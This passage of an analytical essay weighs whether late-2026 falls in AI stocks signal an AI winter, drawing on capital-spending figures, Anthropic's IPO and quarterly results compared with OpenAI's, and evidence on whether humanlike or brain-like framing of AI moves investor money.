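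AI stocks fell again on 4 December, when Nvidia lost 7.8% and CoreWeave about 12% after investors learned that OpenAI was missing its revenue targets. But more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell that day, as Associated Press' *Drops for Nvidia and other AI stocks erase Wall Street's gain* (2026) notes, so investors were worried about AI in particular.

By contrast, capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). Their planned spending for the whole year rose from about $640 billion in January to between $720 billion and $740 billion by October. But growth may be about to pause. They had spent about $515 billion by the end of September, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter, roughly the same as in the third.

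Share prices fell partly because this spending was so high. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market* that in late October, five technology companies' plans to spend as much as $828 billion this year helped cut the value of the Nasdaq 100 by $1 trillion. The fall in share prices that month was therefore not a sign of falling investment.

Research funding is harder to track, because companies can use the same chips to train new models or to answer customers' questions. A company could stop building data centres and continue research on the chips it has, or keep building and give researchers a smaller share of the chips. A better sign of a winter would be if loss-making laboratories could no longer raise money. Marcus called Anthropic's sale of shares to the public on 19 November the critical question.

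According to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026), Anthropic raised $81 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. It had planned to sell 825 million at $70 to $78, which would have raised about $61 billion at the middle of that range. The sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Marcus had said it would be lucky to get that much and had hoped for $2 trillion. Investors valued the company below that hope but still gave it more money than it first sought, which isn't how they behave in an AI winter, though one sale can't show how they will behave next year.

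### Whether revenue can catch up

The bubble argument is mostly about whether AI companies' revenue will grow fast enough to pay for the data centres. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) gives Anthropic's results from the company's securities filing. The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026) gives OpenAI's results for the same quarter.

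| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17 billion | $10 billion |
| Compared with a year earlier | About 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Operating loss | $0.57 billion | $10.9 billion (adjusted) |
| Operating loss per dollar of revenue | 3 cents | $1.09 |

The revenue gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is smaller than it looks, because Anthropic counts sales through its partners in full and OpenAI doesn't. The gap in losses is so large that it is unlikely to be due to accounting. The $81 billion Anthropic raised would cover its operating losses for more than 30 years at its third-quarter rate, but the same sum would last OpenAI less than two years.

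Anthropic also reported a net loss of $23.3 billion for the quarter. Most of it was an accounting charge on notes that their holders can convert into shares, so the loss is a poor measure of whether customers pay enough. The company's future spending commitments are more serious. They total about $895 billion, mostly for computing, which is 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The company can afford them if revenue keeps growing quickly. But quarterly growth slowed from about 144% to about 47%, and with commitments that large, the company can't easily cut back if growth stops.

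OpenAI's revenue seems to have stopped growing, at least for now. At the end of November, its annualised revenue (a recent month's sales multiplied by twelve) was about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its fourth-quarter target, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). The target must have been a little over $60 billion.

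If the four big companies' $730 billion of spending in 2026 buys things that last five years on average, they need to earn back roughly $146 billion a year before they pay for electricity or make a profit. OpenAI and Anthropic together have revenue of about $118 billion a year, and they have many costs besides renting computers. The big companies also rent computing power to thousands of other customers and use it in their own products, and buildings last much longer than chips. The calculation therefore doesn't prove that the spending is a mistake, but it does show that investors are paying for growth that hasn't happened yet and will have to do so again for 2027's spending.

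The money will also become harder to find. JP Morgan estimates that the data centres planned for 2026 to 2030 will cost $5 trillion to $7 trillion, according to the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI*. The bank thinks the hyperscalers could pay for 2026 with their own cash and safe bonds. By 2030 it expects them to need more than $1.4 trillion a year, which is more than today's markets can supply. Lenders will therefore have much more influence later in the decade, and a loss of confidence then could stop construction, which this November's fall in share prices has not done.

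### The case for a correction without a winter

Wells Stringham, a consultant who helps mid-sized companies use AI, thinks investors are right to ask when the spending will pay off. He sees too many budgets that executives drew up for a press release or from fear of falling behind. He thinks sceptical investors are separating spending from results, not concluding that AI has failed. New technologies, he argues, typically go through inflated expectations, then disappointment, then real productivity. One of his unglamorous examples of useful work is sorting the hundreds or thousands of documents that new clients bring to professional firms. This took junior staff up to a week, and with AI it can take less than a day.

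Stringham makes a living from AI projects, so he has a reason to expect a soft landing. The pattern of disappointment and recovery he describes fits some technologies better than others, and expert systems never regained their old position. But he makes a good point about treating AI as many tools at different stages. The research firm Gartner predicts that more than 40% of projects with AI agents will be canceled by the end of 2027, but companies could cancel most of them and still pay for AI for software testing.

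The internet is the usual precedent. Tiff Macklem, the governor of the Bank of Canada, told a meeting of central bankers in July that it "proved to be better than anybody imagined" but that there was still a dot-com bubble. Pearl (2026), in *What Went on at This Meeting of Powerful Central Bankers*, contrasts this with a darker forecast by the novelist Cory Doctorow, who expects most of the large models to disappear when the investment mania ends, because keeping the data centres running won't be profitable.

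Doctorow's forecast would mean a winter for large models, if not for all of AI. It requires that customers won't pay enough to cover even the cost of running already trained models. That is a much stronger claim than Marcus's, because a company can fail to earn back the cost of training and still earn enough to keep running its models. In that case, its shareholders would lose their money, and a new owner could buy the data centres cheaply. Research would suffer more than the service, because a company can postpone training a new model.

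The evidence up to early December 2026 shows a fall in AI share prices but no fall in funding. A cut in capital spending during 2027 looks quite possible, particularly if OpenAI's revenue stays flat. Such a cut would count towards an AI winter only if it lasted for years and extended to the laboratories' research.

### Whether framing moves money

Investors attributed the falls in November to returns, financing, Nvidia's management and the midterm elections. None of the market reports mentions descriptions of AI as humanlike. This is weak evidence against CleanTechnica's theory, because the theory explains why prices rose, and investors who paid too much for a good story might not know that it had influenced them.

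There is a well-known case in which a word alone seems to have moved money. The finance researchers Michael Cooper, Orlin Dimitrov and Raghavendra Rau (2001), in *A Rose.com by Any Other Name*, studied companies that changed to internet-style names during the dot-com boom. They used an event study, which compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that would be normal at the time:

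abnormal return = the share's return − its expected return

Over the ten days around the announcement, the renamed companies' daily returns exceeded those of similar shares by a total of about 74 percentage points. The effect was about as large for companies that did little business on the internet, so investors seem to have paid for the name. The gains did not reverse soon afterwards. Rau, Cooper and colleagues found that after the crash, companies gained value by dropping their internet names.

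This is good evidence that a fashionable label can raise a share price during a boom. But ".com" identified a company's industry without comparing its product to a person. An event study of companies that add "AI" to their names couldn't isolate the effect of such a comparison either, because "artificial intelligence" is both a humanlike term and the name of an industry popular with investors.

Legal cases over AI washing, or falsely claiming to use AI, also suggest that the label has commercial value. In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia of Toronto and Global Predictions of San Francisco, agreed to pay a total of $400,000 to settle US Securities and Exchange Commission charges that they had made such claims. In April 2025 federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud, alleging that the founder had raised more than $40 million by presenting purchases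 as automated when workers were completing them by hand.

If the allegations about Nate are true, its investors were misled about a fact, namely how much of the work its software did. A brain comparison is harder to prosecute because no agreed standard exists for calling a model brain-like. Companies can therefore use it freely, and regulators' cases can't be used to measure how much money it attracts.

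None of this evidence separates the effect of brain framing, or of humanlike framing in general, from the other reasons to invest in AI. An event study could compare announcements that describe a product as brain-like with similar ones that don't. But it would have to account for the real news that a product launch also gives investors, and it couldn't include startups such as Pathway, whose shares don't trade daily. An experiment would be cleaner because, as in the test suggested for trust, professional investors could read the same material with or without a passage about brain recordings. They would then say how much they would invest.

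Hou and colleagues' experiment, in which humanlike wording had little effect on the public, suggests that brain comparisons would have only a small effect on investors. A small effect could still matter if it changed an investor's view of AGI. Suppose a company would be worth $50 trillion if it built AGI first and $0.5 trillion otherwise. An investor who gives it a 1% chance would value it at about $1 trillion, and one who gives it a 2% chance at about $1.5 trillion, which happens to be Anthropic's price. That one-point difference in belief, too small for any survey to detect, changes the valuation by about half a trillion dollars. It is doubtful that brain comparisons change beliefs even that much, since the forecasters who expect AGI soonest rely on other evidence.
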